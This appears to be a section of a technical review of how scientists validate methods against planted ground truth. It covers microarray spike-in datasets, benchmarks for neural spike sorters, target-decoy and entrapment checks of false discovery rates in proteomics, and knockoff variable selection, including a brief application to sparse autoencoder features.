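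Still, leaving out the empty probe sets can hide real mistakes. In Choe and colleagues' ordinary fly samples, about 60% of the genes on the array gave no detectable signal, and a method that reports changes in absent genes is wrong. Schuster and colleagues counted the two kinds of negative separately. After re-centring on the equal probe sets, they selected results at an estimated FDR of 10% and got 1,057 correct findings, 180 false ones among the equal probe sets and 1,729 false ones among the empty probe sets. Without the empty probe sets, they would have missed most of the errors, and a combined count would not have shown where the errors came from.

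### Why the data could not test FDR control

Choe and colleagues' finding that software underestimated the FDR faced a separate objection. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has really changed. The p-values of unchanged genes should therefore be uniformly distributed. Fodor, Tickle and Richardson (2007) explain in *Towards the uniform distribution of null P values on Affymetrix microarrays* that only 1% of these genes should have a p-value of 0.01 or less.

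FDR methods assume that the p-values of unchanged probe sets are uniformly distributed. The Golden Spike data have 12,666 unchanged probe sets, so about 127 should have p-values below 0.01 by chance. If 1,000 probe sets in total fall below 0.01, a simple estimate of the FDR is 127 out of 1,000, or 13%. But suppose something skews the p-values so that 5% of the unchanged probe sets fall below 0.01. Then 633 of the 1,000 are false positives, and the true FDR is 63%. The error comes from the skewed p-values, since the FDR calculation itself is correct.

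*A reanalysis of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset* (Dabney and Storey, 2006) showed that the p-values of the unchanged genes were indeed much too small, so the data couldn't establish that the FDR methods themselves were at fault. A biologist who relied on the whole analysis would still have been misled.

Dabney and Storey attributed the skewed p-values to the way the experiment was replicated. Choe and colleagues had made one control sample and one spiked sample and measured each three times. Any accidental difference between the two samples would recur on all three pairs of arrays and look like a real change. A simulation of this design gave similarly skewed p-values.

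In a reply printed with Dabney and Storey's critique, Choe's team said the simulation assumed far too much accidental variation. They had mixed the RNAs meant to be equal in both samples before dividing them, so a pipetting error would shift them all by the same factor, and by less than 0.3%. They said the simulated p-values were uniform under realistic settings.

In *Putative null distributions corresponding to tests of differential expression*, Gaile and Miecznikowski (2007) traced the problem to the processing before the test. All 152 processed versions of the data had skewed p-values, and the skew varied with brightness, which the replicate explanation doesn't predict. That explanation also implies that false increases and false decreases should be equally common, but they weren't in eight of the ten best versions. Re-centring on the equal probe sets alone removed most of the lopsidedness,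 but the p-values still weren't uniform. Gaile and Miecznikowski nonetheless agree with Dabney and Storey that the dataset is unsuitable for judging FDR methods.

Fodor and colleagues also found skewed p-values in another control dataset, where only 42 RNAs differed against a constant background of human RNA, so the unusual design of the Golden Spike experiment can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that three arrays per condition are too few to estimate each gene's variability reliably.

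### How much of the benchmark survives

Pearson defends the data by arguing that a ranking, and therefore an AUC, doesn't need valid p-values. In Pearson's view, the dataset can still be used to compare methods if the equal probe sets are the only negatives and the data are re-centred on them.

The re-centred benchmark still has limits. Re-centring requires knowing which RNAs are equal, which nobody knows in an ordinary experiment. Pearson acknowledges that the high concentrations and the repeated measurements of a single pair of samples may favour methods that rank by size of change. Many of the scores are also nearly tied, and the top two combinations in the main comparison differ by only 0.002. Pearson recommends the benchmark only for identifying combinations that do particularly badly, such as DFW with a t-test, which scored 0.794, and not as a reliable guide to the best method.

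Researchers kept using the data, with varying care. *BGX* (2007), which introduced a program for analysing arrays, called the data "fully controlled". *Use of normalization methods for analysis of microarrays* (2008) excluded the empty probe sets because their signal interfered with every method it studied. *A first principles approach to differential expression in microarray data analysis* (2009) still counted equal and empty probe sets together as negatives. *Variation-preserving normalization unveils blind spots in gene expression profiling* (2017) used the equal RNAs as known negatives and chose the dataset because its method was designed for data this unbalanced.

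Pearson asked for new control datasets with:

- realistic concentrations
- both increases and decreases
- no link between an RNA's concentration and the size of its change
- as many arrays as the larger studies of the day

Zhu, Miecznikowski and Halfon (2010), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II*, met most of these requests with the Platinum Spike dataset. Halfon had worked on the original experiment. The new experiment used 18 arrays, with three separately prepared samples for each of two conditions. It included 5,749 RNAs, of which 1,146 went up and 947 went down. Both conditions had the same total amount of labelled RNA, and the brightness was in the usual range.

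The p-values of unchanged genes were still not uniform, which is further evidence that the original design was not the only cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhu and colleagues pooled repeated measurements of the same sample with measurements of separate samples, though they did check that preparing separate samples added little variation.

The rankings also changed. Using the mismatched probes to correct for stray RNA had worked best on the Golden Spike data, but ignoring those probes worked best on the Platinum Spike data. Making all the arrays comparable in one step helped on the balanced data but hurt on the unbalanced data, where it erased part of the true difference. The best methods still differed when Zhu and colleagues tested only those available in 2005, so newer software doesn't explain the change. They concluded that there may be no single best method for all microarray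 experiments. To choose well, a biologist would need to know how unbalanced the changes in a sample are, which is unknown in a real experiment.

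## How do neuroscientists test programs that sort spikes?

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes (unrelated to the spike-ins of genomics). To record many neurons at once, neuroscientists push a thin probe covered in electrodes into the brain. Each electrode picks up voltages from all the active neurons nearby, and each neuron usually shows up on several electrodes. Spike sorting means working out which neuron fired when. The common Neuropixels 1.0 probe records on 384 channels, far too many to sort by hand, so laboratories use programs called sorters. For an ordinary recording, nobody knows whether a sorter's answer is right.

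### How a sorter works

Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, describe the steps that almost all sorters share. After filtering the raw voltages, a sorter will:

1. detect peaks, the moments when the voltage departs sharply from the background
2. extract features, which means reducing the shape of each peak to a few numbers
3. cluster the peaks, so that each group of similar ones ideally comes from one neuron
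4. match templates, by averaging each group into a typical spike shape and searching the whole recording for places where that shape fits

The last step, template matching, helps with overlapping spikes. If one neuron lowers the voltage by 80 microvolts and its neighbour lowers it by 60, an electrode that picks up both at once records a single dip of 140. A peak detector finds one event, and the clustering step might assign it to a third neuron. Subtracting the first neuron's spike shape can reveal the second neuron's spike in what is left.

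The probe also tends to move relative to the brain, which is known as drift. A neuron that starts level with one electrode may later be level with the next, so its spikes change shape on every electrode. Many sorters try to correct for drift before they look for spikes.

A sorter returns groups of spikes, which neuroscientists call units. A unit can miss some of a neuron's spikes or include another neuron's. A sorter can also split one neuron into two units, merge two neurons into one unit, or report a unit that matches no neuron.

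### Scoring a sorter on one neuron

If the true firing times of a neuron are known, testers can look for the unit that matches it best. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, count a spike as matched if the sorter placed it within a millisecond of a true one. They then calculate

accuracy = matched / (matched + missed + false)

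For example, suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times and the best unit contained 900 spikes, 850 of which matched. The sorter missed 150 spikes and added 50 false ones, so its accuracy is 850 / 1,050, or 81%. Its recall is 85% and its precision is 94%. If the sorter had instead merged this neuron with another that also fired 1,000 times, it would have matched every spike but added 1,000 false ones, so its accuracy would have been 50%.

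Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, use a slightly different score: 1 minus the share of the unit's spikes that are false, minus the share of the neuron's spikes that the sorter missed. The first example then scores 1 − 50/900 − 150/1,000, or 79%. Both papers count the neurons that score above 80%, so this neuron would count as found in the other paper but not in this one. Pachitariu and colleagues also require spikes to match within 0.2 milliseconds, so percentages from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

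### Three sources of known spikes

In a paired recording, researchers place a second electrode inside or against one neuron near the probe to record when that neuron fires. None of the data is simulated. But the probe may pick up hundreds of neurons, and researchers usually know the firing times of only one, so they can score only the unit found by the program that best matches that neuron.

In a hybrid recording, researchers take the spike shape of a well-isolated neuron and add copies of it to a real recording at times they choose. They can plant several neurons this way while keeping the real background. They can also track a sorter's errors over time. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, for example, counts missed and false spikes in ten-second stretches. The weakness of this method is that the spike shapes usually come from an earlier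 round of sorting, which leaves out neurons that sorters can't isolate.

In a full simulation, researchers know every spike. Buccino and Einevoll (2020) describe MEArec, a simulator that comes with 13 detailed computer models of neurons from rat cortex. It calculates the currents that cross each cell's membrane during a spike. It then places the cell at many random positions and angles near a virtual probe and calculates the voltage at every electrode to build a library of spike shapes. To make a recording, it picks shapes from the library, adds them together at random firing times, and adds noise.

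| Test | What is real | What is known | What it can't score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Everything | Usually one neuron's spikes | The other neurons, and units that match no neuron |
| Hybrid | The background, and usually the shapes of the added spikes | The added neurons' spikes | The original neurons, false units in the background, and neurons too hard to isolate in the first place |
| Full simulation | At most some ingredients, such as measured spike shapes | Every spike | Errors caused by anything the simulator leaves out |

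A simulator also lets testers change one thing at a time. Buccino and Einevoll made four recordings with identical spikes but noise of 5, 10, 20 and 30 microvolts, and three more that differed only in how fast the neurons drifted. Any difference in a sorter's score within a set must come from the noise or the drift, so each set shows how the score changes as that one factor increases. Users can also set the share of spikes that overlap, or make spikes smaller and wider when a neuron fires in a rapid burst, as happens in real neurons.

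The simulations use a simplified rule for bursts, and the branches of some simulated cells pass straight through the probe. Recordings from freely moving animals also contain movement artefacts that are hard to simulate. Buccino and Einevoll therefore argue that nobody should validate sorters on simulations alone.

### SpikeForest and the search for a best sorter

Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest because almost every comparison of sorters had appeared in a paper promoting a new sorter. They gathered 650 recordings with about 35,000 known units from eleven laboratories and ran ten popular sorters on them. The collection included paired recordings, simulated recordings and one hand-sorted set. Nearly all the known units came from simulations, since a paired recording usually has only one known neuron.

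No sorter was best overall. Four were each among the most accurate in at least six of the 13 sets of recordings. MountainSort4, for example, did particularly well on recordings from probes with only one or four electrodes, while IronClust did well on simulated and drifting recordings. The ranking also depended on the measure used. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best in ten sets by average accuracy, but ranked much lower by the number of neurons it found with at least 80% accuracy.

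Some of the rankings are based on very few neurons. One paired set had 15 known neurons, of which only 11 were strong enough for any sorter to find. A single wrong split or merge could change a sorter's average by up to 5 percentage points, which was enough to determine which sorter ranked first.

The collection also offered a check on the simulations. In the paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, so false spikes were a bigger problem than missed ones. In the simulated recordings, the reverse was often true. Magland and colleagues took this difference as a sign that even sophisticated simulations may not reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real brains. The simulated recordings may not be what clinical laboratories call commutable.

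The developers of four of the ten sorters, including IronClust and SpyKING CIRCUS, had used SpikeForest's data to improve them. Magland and colleagues expected this to inflate the scores only slightly, because each sorter used the same settings on every recording and it would be hard to fit 650 varied recordings by adjusting a few dozen settings. This is a good argument about settings, but developers can also redesign an algorithm until it does well on familiar data. Comparing those four sorters with the other six is therefore not quite fair, even if every score is close to what the sorter would get on a new recording.

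SpikeForest also didn't report false-positive units. It scored only the best match to each known neuron, so a sorter that found ten real neurons and reported ninety false ones would have scored the same as one that found only the ten. Magland and colleagues noticed that Kilosort2, one of the strongest sorters, produced the most false units in the simulated data. They planned to add a score for false units, which they could compute only on the simulations.

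Neuroscientists have also tested the signs that laboratories use to decide whether to trust a unit when they have no answer key. Two of these are how strong the unit's spikes are compared with the noise and how often it breaks the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. A unit with many spikes closer together than that probably mixes several neurons. In one set of simulated recordings, both signs predicted accuracy for IronClust, but only the firing rate did for Kilosort2 and MountainSort4. A laboratory that learned to judge units from one sorter could therefore be misled after switching to another.

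Researchers use these results to choose sorters. For *Deltas' and spindles' cross-area synchronization and ripple subtypes* (2026), neuroscientists ran six sorters on recordings from four-electrode probes and kept the neurons that at least two sorters found. Where no two agreed, they used MountainSort4, partly because of its SpikeForest scores. That choice suits their probes, since MountainSort4 did well on four-electrode recordings, but would have been harder to justify for a Neuropixels recording.

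### Kilosort4 and a harder simulation

Pachitariu and colleagues, who developed Kilosort4, one of the most widely used sorters, think the existing paired recordings are too easy a test because they are very short and come from anaesthetised animals, so they have little drift and less activity than long recordings from awake animals. Several sorters scored about equally well on SpikeForest's paired recordings. The same was true in Pachitariu and colleagues' own simulations without drift, as long as the neurons had strong spikes.

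The objection isn't entirely accurate, because SpikeForest included 29 paired recordings from awake, moving mice. But the complaint about length is fair, since most of its paired recordings lasted 20 minutes or less.

Pachitariu and colleagues were also dissatisfied with simulators based on cell models, because the spike shapes fell outside the range they saw in real brains. An earlier study had used such a simulation and found that Kilosort2 reported many false units. Pachitariu and colleagues ran the same simulation at double speed, which halves the length of every spike, and concluded that the unrealistic shapes had caused the false units.

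One team built its own simulation from real spikes. To simulate a probe drifting past neurons, they needed to know how each neuron's spikes look from many positions, but a probe that stays still records them from only one. They searched 512 real recordings and found 11 in which the probe had moved at least 40 micrometres, the distance after which its pattern of electrodes repeats. This movement let them average each neuron's spikes at 20 depths, which gave them 597 usable neurons.

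Each simulated recording had 600 neurons to find and 600 weaker sources of spikes as background. The recordings covered six conditions, including no drift, slow drift, quick jerks, and a sudden shift of 30 micrometres halfway through. Kilosort4 generally found 80–90% of the neurons, while IronClust, the best sorter outside the Kilosort family, found about 50%. After the sudden shift, some sorters scored almost exactly 50% on many neurons because they treated each one as two units, one before the shift and one after.

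The team took some care with the comparison, such as adjusting the detection thresholds of the strongest rivals to get their best performance. But a version of Kilosort had found all 597 of the neurons used, in the original recordings, and Kilosort had also estimated how far the probe had moved. The team then dropped about a quarter of the candidates because their shapes changed too much with depth. The test was therefore unlikely to include neurons that Kilosort tends to miss.

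Pachitariu and colleagues' hybrid test has the same weakness. They ran Kilosort4 on three recordings with little drift, took 100 of the neurons it isolated in each, and added these back at another place on the probe. They then tested how well ten sorters could find them, and Kilosort4 did best. One of the team's own objections to hybrid tests is that they "depend on finding the neurons in the first place", and it applies here because Kilosort4 had found the neurons they added.

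It is hard to say how much this helped Kilosort4. Any good sorter should be able to find a clear spike shape, whichever program isolated it first. Kilosort4 also did well, though not best, in a later simulation by Garcia and colleagues, who generated spike shapes from a formula.

### Testing one step at a time

A low score for a whole sorter doesn't show which step went wrong. Clustering might fail because the method is poor or because the peak detector passed it the wrong peaks. Garcia and colleagues separated these causes by giving each step the true output of the step before it. This needs a full simulation because in a hybrid recording, for example, the added spikes are a tiny fraction of the total, and testers can't tell whether most of the detected peaks are correct.

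In one study, the main simulated recordings lasted 30 minutes and had 500 neurons around a Neuropixels probe. The researchers gave four clustering methods the exact time of every spike, so none of the errors could come from peak detection. The best method still found only 420 of the 500 neurons. Most of the neurons it missed had weak spikes. Low firing rates caused less trouble.

Next they gave four template-matching methods a perfect set of templates. The methods performed similarly overall, but Wobble was best at separating overlapping spikes. It was slightly slower than the others, so its value depends on whether a laboratory cares about neurons that fire together.

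Drift was the biggest problem. Garcia and colleagues made a still version and a moving version of each recording, with the same neurons and firing times. They corrected the moving version in the usual way, by estimating the movement and interpolating, which means using a weighted average of nearby electrodes to calculate what an electrode would have recorded if it had stayed in place. Every clustering and template-matching method did much worse on the corrected version than on the still one, although a perfect correction would have made the two identical.

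The fault could have been in the estimate of the movement or in the interpolation. The group had already found that sorting gets worse even when the sorter receives the true movement, which suggested that interpolation was at fault. They tried shifting the templates to follow the neurons, instead of shifting the recorded voltages, but accuracy was about the same. They then supplied the exact shape of each neuron's spikes at every position, which is only possible in a simulation. This worked better than either kind of interpolation, but sorting was still worse than it was without drift.

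So better interpolation would recover only part of the loss. For now, Garcia and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the probe as still as they can, and to turn the correction off if the estimated movement is below 10 micrometres.

Results for single steps don't always predict how a whole sorter will behave, because later steps can repair earlier mistakes. Pachitariu and colleagues tested Kilosort4 by switching off one part at a time. Switching off the part that allows for different depths of the brain moving by different amounts made very little difference, even though their simulations contained a good deal of this movement. They suspect that the clustering step made up for the missing part.

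### When the test and the sorter share a method

Garcia and colleagues also warn that a hybrid test can be circular. Spikes added to a drifting recording have to drift with it, or they will stand out. Nobody knows exactly how a real probe moved, so the testers have to estimate the probe's motion, and a sorter that uses the same estimate has an unfair advantage.

Suppose the brain moved 15 micrometres but the testers' program estimates 20. The testers then move their added spikes by 20. A sorter that uses the same program also corrects by 20, so the added neuron appears still. A sorter with a more accurate program corrects by 15, which leaves the added neuron 5 micrometres out of place. The second sorter gets the lower score, even though it would do better on the real neurons in the same recording. Garcia and colleagues suggest making the motion correction consistent across all the sorters,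 possibly by running it once before the test begins.

The same thing can happen outside neuroscience whenever the test data follow a method's own assumptions, for example if researchers test a sparse autoencoder on simulated activations that are sums of a few patterns.

A milder version of the problem arises when researchers choose a sorter's parts using the same simulator they later use to test it. Garcia and colleagues built a new sorter, Lupin, by combining the methods that had done best at each step. In their simulations, Lupin beat Kilosort4 with and without drift, which they called "somewhat expected". As with the Golden Spike data, the team that ran the comparison had also assembled the winner. Lupin also did well on four other simulated probe layouts, but those came from the same simulator.

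They then ran the sorters on three real recordings. Lupin found about as many good units as Kilosort4 on average, and fewer that looked like noise. The recordings had no ground truth, so they judged the units with automatic quality checks. The developers of two of these checks had tuned them on Kilosort4's output, which may have favoured Kilosort4, so the result is reasonable evidence that Lupin is competitive on real data, though not that it is better.

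The two teams also disagree about false units. Garcia and colleagues found that Kilosort4 reported many of them, especially after motion correction. Pachitariu and colleagues found that it reported about as many as other sorters, generally 50 to 100 per simulation. One reason may be that Pachitariu and colleagues counted only units that passed a check on the refractory period, because users would discard the rest, while Garcia and colleagues kept every unit. The spike shapes also differed, and Pachitariu and colleagues had blamed unrealistic shapes for Kilosort2's false units. Running both simulations with the same counting rule would help separate these explanations.

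### Neurons that are missing from simpler tests

Real neurons vary widely in how often they fire, how far their spikes spread and where they sit in the brain. In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, Laquitaine, Imbeni and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier simulations didn't account for how this variety affects sorting. They used a far more detailed model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and Pokorny, 2026) describes the full model, which has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion connections. Laquitaine and colleagues simulated recordings from a smaller circuit within it, using virtual copies of a Neuropixels probe and a denser probe.

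Modern sorters isolated only about 10% of all the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe, including those that are faint or rarely fire. Kilosort4 found 80–90% in its developers' simulation, but Pachitariu and colleagues scored only the 600 neurons with stronger spikes and treated the weaker sources as background. They also copied the firing patterns from neurons that a sorter had already detected, which fired 12.6 times a second on average. Much of the gap probably arises because simpler tests leave out the neurons that are hard to detect or don't count them as misses.

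The 10% figure also depends on how realistic the cell models are. Garcia and colleagues point out that almost all available models come from experiments on tissue outside the living brain, where spikes have different shapes.

Whether a sorter found a neuron depended on the neuron's firing rate, how far its spikes spread, which layer of the cortex it was in, and its synaptic type, such as whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Laquitaine and colleagues checked how well the recorded activity could distinguish between different stimuli given to the simulated cortex. Recording only a tenth of the neurons didn't reduce this ability, but the biases in which neurons the sorters found cut it by nearly half. An average accuracy score would not reveal these biases, because two sorters can find the same number of neurons equally well and still miss different kinds.

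## How can planted false answers measure an error rate?

SpikeForest could count the known neurons that a sorter missed, but in a real recording it couldn't count the false units that the sorter reported. Planted true answers generally have this limit. To measure how often a method reports false answers, researchers can plant answers they know to be false and count how many the method reports. Scientists who identify proteins have done this since 2007, and statisticians later developed a version for choosing variables.

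### Target-decoy competition

To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short pieces called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and weighs the fragments, which produces a spectrum. A search program then compares each spectrum with the peptides in a database and picks the best match. The program nearly always finds a best match, even if the true peptide isn't in the database, so some matches are wrong.

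Target-decoy competition adds a false entry, or decoy, for every real entry, or target, usually by reversing or shuffling the real sequence. The method relies on the assumption that a wrong match is as likely to land on a decoy as on a target. If 19 spectra match decoys above a certain score, then about 19 of the target matches above that score are probably wrong, but the method can't identify which ones.

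The program ranks all the matches by score and takes the longest list for which

(*D* + 1) / *T* ≤ α

where *D* is the number of decoys in the list, *T* is the number of targets and α is the highest FDR the user will accept. It then reports the targets. For example, a list with 2,000 targets and 19 decoys has an estimated FDR of 20 / 2,000, or 1%.

The extra 1 matters for short lists. Without it, a list of three targets and no decoys would have an estimated FDR of zero. According to *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (2020), the procedure provably controls the FDR if it includes the extra 1 and each wrong match is independently as likely to be a decoy as a target. One drawback is that a program with a 1% FDR limit can't report anything unless it has at least 100 targets.

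Competition doesn't need p-values, which were badly skewed in the Golden Spike data, but it does need good decoys. Madej and Lam (2025), in *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries*, point out that the equal-chance assumption depends strongly on how people make the decoys, and *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022) notes that little is known about whether it holds. The result also depends on chance, since another shuffle would give a slightly different list. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) calls reliance on a single set of decoys a clear deficiency of the method.

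Even if the assumption holds for single matches, it can fail in later steps. Samaras and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reanalysis of ProteomicsDB* how this happens when a program combines peptides into proteins. A wrong match to a target may land on a protein that is in the sample, so the protein is still a correct finding, whereas a match to a decoy always points to a false protein. Counting decoys therefore overestimates the number of false proteins, and the program rejects too many real ones. The usual fix is to compare each protein with its own decoy and keep only the one with the higher score, which removes most decoys of proteins that are present.

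An error in the opposite direction can arise when two groups of proteins share a peptide. Many programs assign the peptide to the group with more peptides of its own. If this is the wrong group, the program may report a false protein that has no corresponding decoy, and so underestimate its FDR. The and colleagues found that this becomes a real problem in large datasets.

### Entrapment

Testers can't detect these failures with a tool's own decoys, because the tool uses those decoys to estimate its error rate. They therefore add a second set of false entries, which the tool processes as if they were real, a method called entrapment. These entries may be shuffled sequences or proteins from a species that isn't in the sample. After the search, testers count how many of them the tool reported and use the count to check the tool's estimated FDR.

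Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, examine three formulas that researchers have used for this:

- lower bound: *N*ᴇ / (*N*ᴛ + *N*ᴇ)
- combined: *N*ᴇ (1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*ᴛ + *N*ᴇ)
- sample: (*N*ᴇ / *r*) / *N*ᴛ

Here *N*ᴛ is the number of original entries the tool reported, *N*ᴇ is the number of entrapment entries it reported, and *r* is the size of the entrapment database divided by the size of the original one.

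Suppose the two databases are the same size, so *r* is 1, and a tool with a claimed FDR of 1% reports 9,930 original entries and 70 entrapment entries. At least 70 of the 10,000 findings are false, so the lower bound is 0.7%. If wrong matches are equally likely to land in either database, about 70 of the reported original entries are false too, and the combined estimate is 140 out of 10,000, or 1.4%. The combined formula tends to overestimate, because a wrong match might be less likely to land on an original entry when many of those entries are already correct findings. The true figure is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, a range that includes the claimed 1%, so the test is inconclusive.

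The tool would have failed if the lower bound had been above 1%, and passed if the combined estimate had been below 1%. Wen and colleagues count an inconclusive result as a tentative mark against a tool, because its developers have to show that it works.

A larger entrapment database narrows the gap. With *r* = 5, the same 70 hits would give a combined estimate of 0.84%, and the tool would pass. But five-sixths of the database would then be false, making the search quite unlike an ordinary one.

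The sample formula gives 70 / 9,930, or about 0.7%, so the tool appears to pass. Wen and colleagues consider this formula invalid because it estimates the false share among the original entries alone, while the tool was meant to control the false share of the whole list. The formula's estimate is usually too low and occasionally too high.

Of the 17 published analyses that Wen and colleagues surveyed, only three were valid. Eight of the others used the sample formula and six used the lower bound, neither of which can normally show that a tool controls its FDR. One of the valid analyses used the combined formula. The other two, including the one by The and colleagues, used the lower bound with an entrapment database at least five times the size of the original, where the lower bound and the combined formula give nearly the same result.

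### A tighter estimate and a check on it

Because the combined formula is often too pessimistic, Wen and colleagues also propose a "paired" formula. Each original peptide gets its own shuffled partner. The number of false findings is then estimated as

*N*ᴇ + *A* + 2*B*

where *A* counts the reported entrapment peptides whose original partner fell below the cutoff, and *B* counts those whose partner was also reported but with a lower score. Dividing by the total number of findings gives the estimated false share.

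*A* and *B* together estimate how many original peptides are false. If neither peptide in a pair is in the sample, each is equally likely to score higher, so for every such pair where only the entrapment peptide passes the cutoff, there should be another where only the original does. *B* is doubled because it covers only half the cases in which both pass. An entrapment peptide whose partner scored higher counts only as one false finding, because the partner may well be real.

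Suppose 45 of the 70 entrapment peptides in the earlier example had partners with higher scores, 24 had partners below the cutoff, and one had a partner that passed with a lower score. The estimate would be 70 + 24 + 2 = 96 false findings out of 10,000, or 0.96%, so the tool would now pass.

Wen and colleagues checked the formulas on a mixture of 18 known proteins. They searched its spectra against the peptides of those proteins plus 636 times as many from the castor bean, and gave every peptide a shuffled partner. Any castor peptide the program reported had to be false, so they could count the errors directly. The combined and paired estimates were very close to the direct count, but the sample formula and the lower bound were too low.

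This is good evidence for the combined formula but weaker evidence for the paired one, because almost every peptide in that database was false, and in that case the two formulas give nearly the same answer. The team also searched against the 18 proteins' peptides alone, averaging over 100 random sets of decoys and entrapment peptides. In this search, the paired estimate closely followed the FDR that the program reported, and the combined estimate was higher. That result favors the paired formula if the reported FDR was accurate, but the search had no independent count of errors to check it against.

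### Three popular tools fail the test

In the older way of collecting data, the mass spectrometer tries to break up one kind of peptide at a time. Wen and colleagues found that four established programs for such data seemed to control their false discovery rate (FDR). In a newer method, data-independent acquisition, the machine breaks up many peptides together, so the spectra are mixtures. The team tested three popular programs for these data at a claimed FDR of 1%, using ten datasets for two of them and four for the third, EncyclopeDIA.

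| Tool | Level | Passed | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | Peptide | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | Protein | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Peptide | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Protein | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Spectronaut | Peptide | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | Protein | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For DIA-NN and Spectronaut, the "peptide" rows count each charge state of a peptide separately. The worst peptide-level results came from single cells, where at least 2.3% of DIA-NN's findings and 3.8% of Spectronaut's were false. Wen and colleagues estimate that DIA-NN reported up to 48% more findings on these data than it would have at a real FDR of 1%. A tool that underestimates its errors therefore has an unfair advantage when tools are compared by how many findings they report at a claimed FDR of 1%.

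Wen and colleagues also answer an objection from Madej and Lam that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment sequences to check tools that rely on shuffled decoys. If shuffled sequences don't behave like real wrong matches, both counts could be wrong in the same way. The objection matters for the passes but not for the failures, because the lower bound is valid as long as the entrapment sequences aren't in the sample. Wen and colleagues found similar results with sequences from the plant *Arabidopsis*, but they acknowledge that neither kind of sequence accounts for errors between peptides with very similar spectra. A tool could therefore pass and still often confuse such peptides.

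### When filtering removes the planted entries

Some databases, such as a catalogue of nearly 10 million gene sequences from human gut microbes, are so large that a single search finds little. Many researchers therefore run a "cascaded" search, where a first search picks out plausible proteins and a second search uses only those. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, show that a cascaded search can pass an ordinary entrapment test even when it fails to control its false discovery rate.

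Suppose a database holds 1,000 proteins that are in the sample and 10,000 that aren't, plus an entrapment protein for each. The first search keeps all 1,000 proteins that are in the sample and, by chance, 0.5% of the rest, or 50 absent proteins and 55 entrapment proteins. The second search therefore has 1,050 original entries and only 55 entrapment entries. If it makes 100 wrong matches, about 95 will land on original entries and 5 on entrapment entries. A tester who assumes that the two sets are the same size will double the 5 and estimate 10 errors instead of 100.

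Yi and Fu solve this by linking each entrapment protein to its original, so that the filter keeps or removes both together. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with known errors. Linked proteins gave estimates that closely matched the true errors and showed that the search failed, whereas separate ones gave estimates that were too low and made the search seem to pass.

The search failed because the filter had also removed too many of its decoys. Linking the decoys to their targets in the same way fixed this. On two real human gut datasets, a cascaded search with linked decoys passed the test and still found 25.7% and 52.1% more peptides than a single search.

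### Knockoffs

In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) used false copies of many variables to decide which of the real ones were related to an outcome. In one application, they looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs.

Shuffling doesn't make good decoys here because real variables are correlated. Suppose mutation A causes resistance, while mutation B has no effect but usually occurs together with A. B will be more common in resistant viruses, but a shuffled copy of B won't be, because shuffling also breaks its link with A. So B could easily score higher than its copy despite having no effect.

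A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables. The knockoff of B is as strongly correlated with A as B is, and the knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the original variables do. The analyst constructs them without looking at the outcome, so they have no effect of their own. Each knockoff should otherwise be as different as possible from its original, or a variable that matters will be hard to distinguish from its copy.

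The analyst then puts the originals and knockoffs into one model and gives each pair a score, *W*. Barber and Candès mainly use the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty for including variables. As the penalty gets smaller, more variables enter the model. The size of *W* is the penalty at which the first member of the pair enters. *W* is positive if the original enters first and negative if the knockoff does.

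For a variable with no effect, the sign of *W* is like a coin toss. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. In the stricter version of the method, called knockoff+, the analyst selects all variables with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest cutoff for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and *q* is the highest acceptable FDR. This is essentially the rule from target-decoy competition, including the extra 1.

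Suppose ten variables have the scores 6.1, 5.4, 4.8, 4.0, 3.3, 2.7, −2.1, 1.6, −0.9 and 0.4, and *q* is 20%.

| Cutoff *t* | Scores of *t* or more | Scores of −*t* or less | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |
| 3.3 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2.7 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |
| 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 1.6 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 43% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 38% |

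The smallest acceptable cutoff is 2.7, so the analyst selects the first six variables. Without the extra 1, the cutoff would be 1.6 and the analyst would select seven. If *q* were 10%, knockoff+ could select variables only if all ten beat their copies, and at 5% it could never select any. The method is therefore of little use when only a few variables matter.

Barber and Candès prove that knockoff+ controls the FDR in a linear model with normally distributed noise and more observations than variables. A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows any relation between the variables and the outcome. But it requires the analyst to know the variables' joint distribution, which analysts usually have to estimate in practice.

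### Knockoffs for the features of a language model

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for SAE features in the small language model Pythia-70M that are related to whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features, measured their activations on 4,096 sentences, and selected 129 features at a target FDR of 10%.

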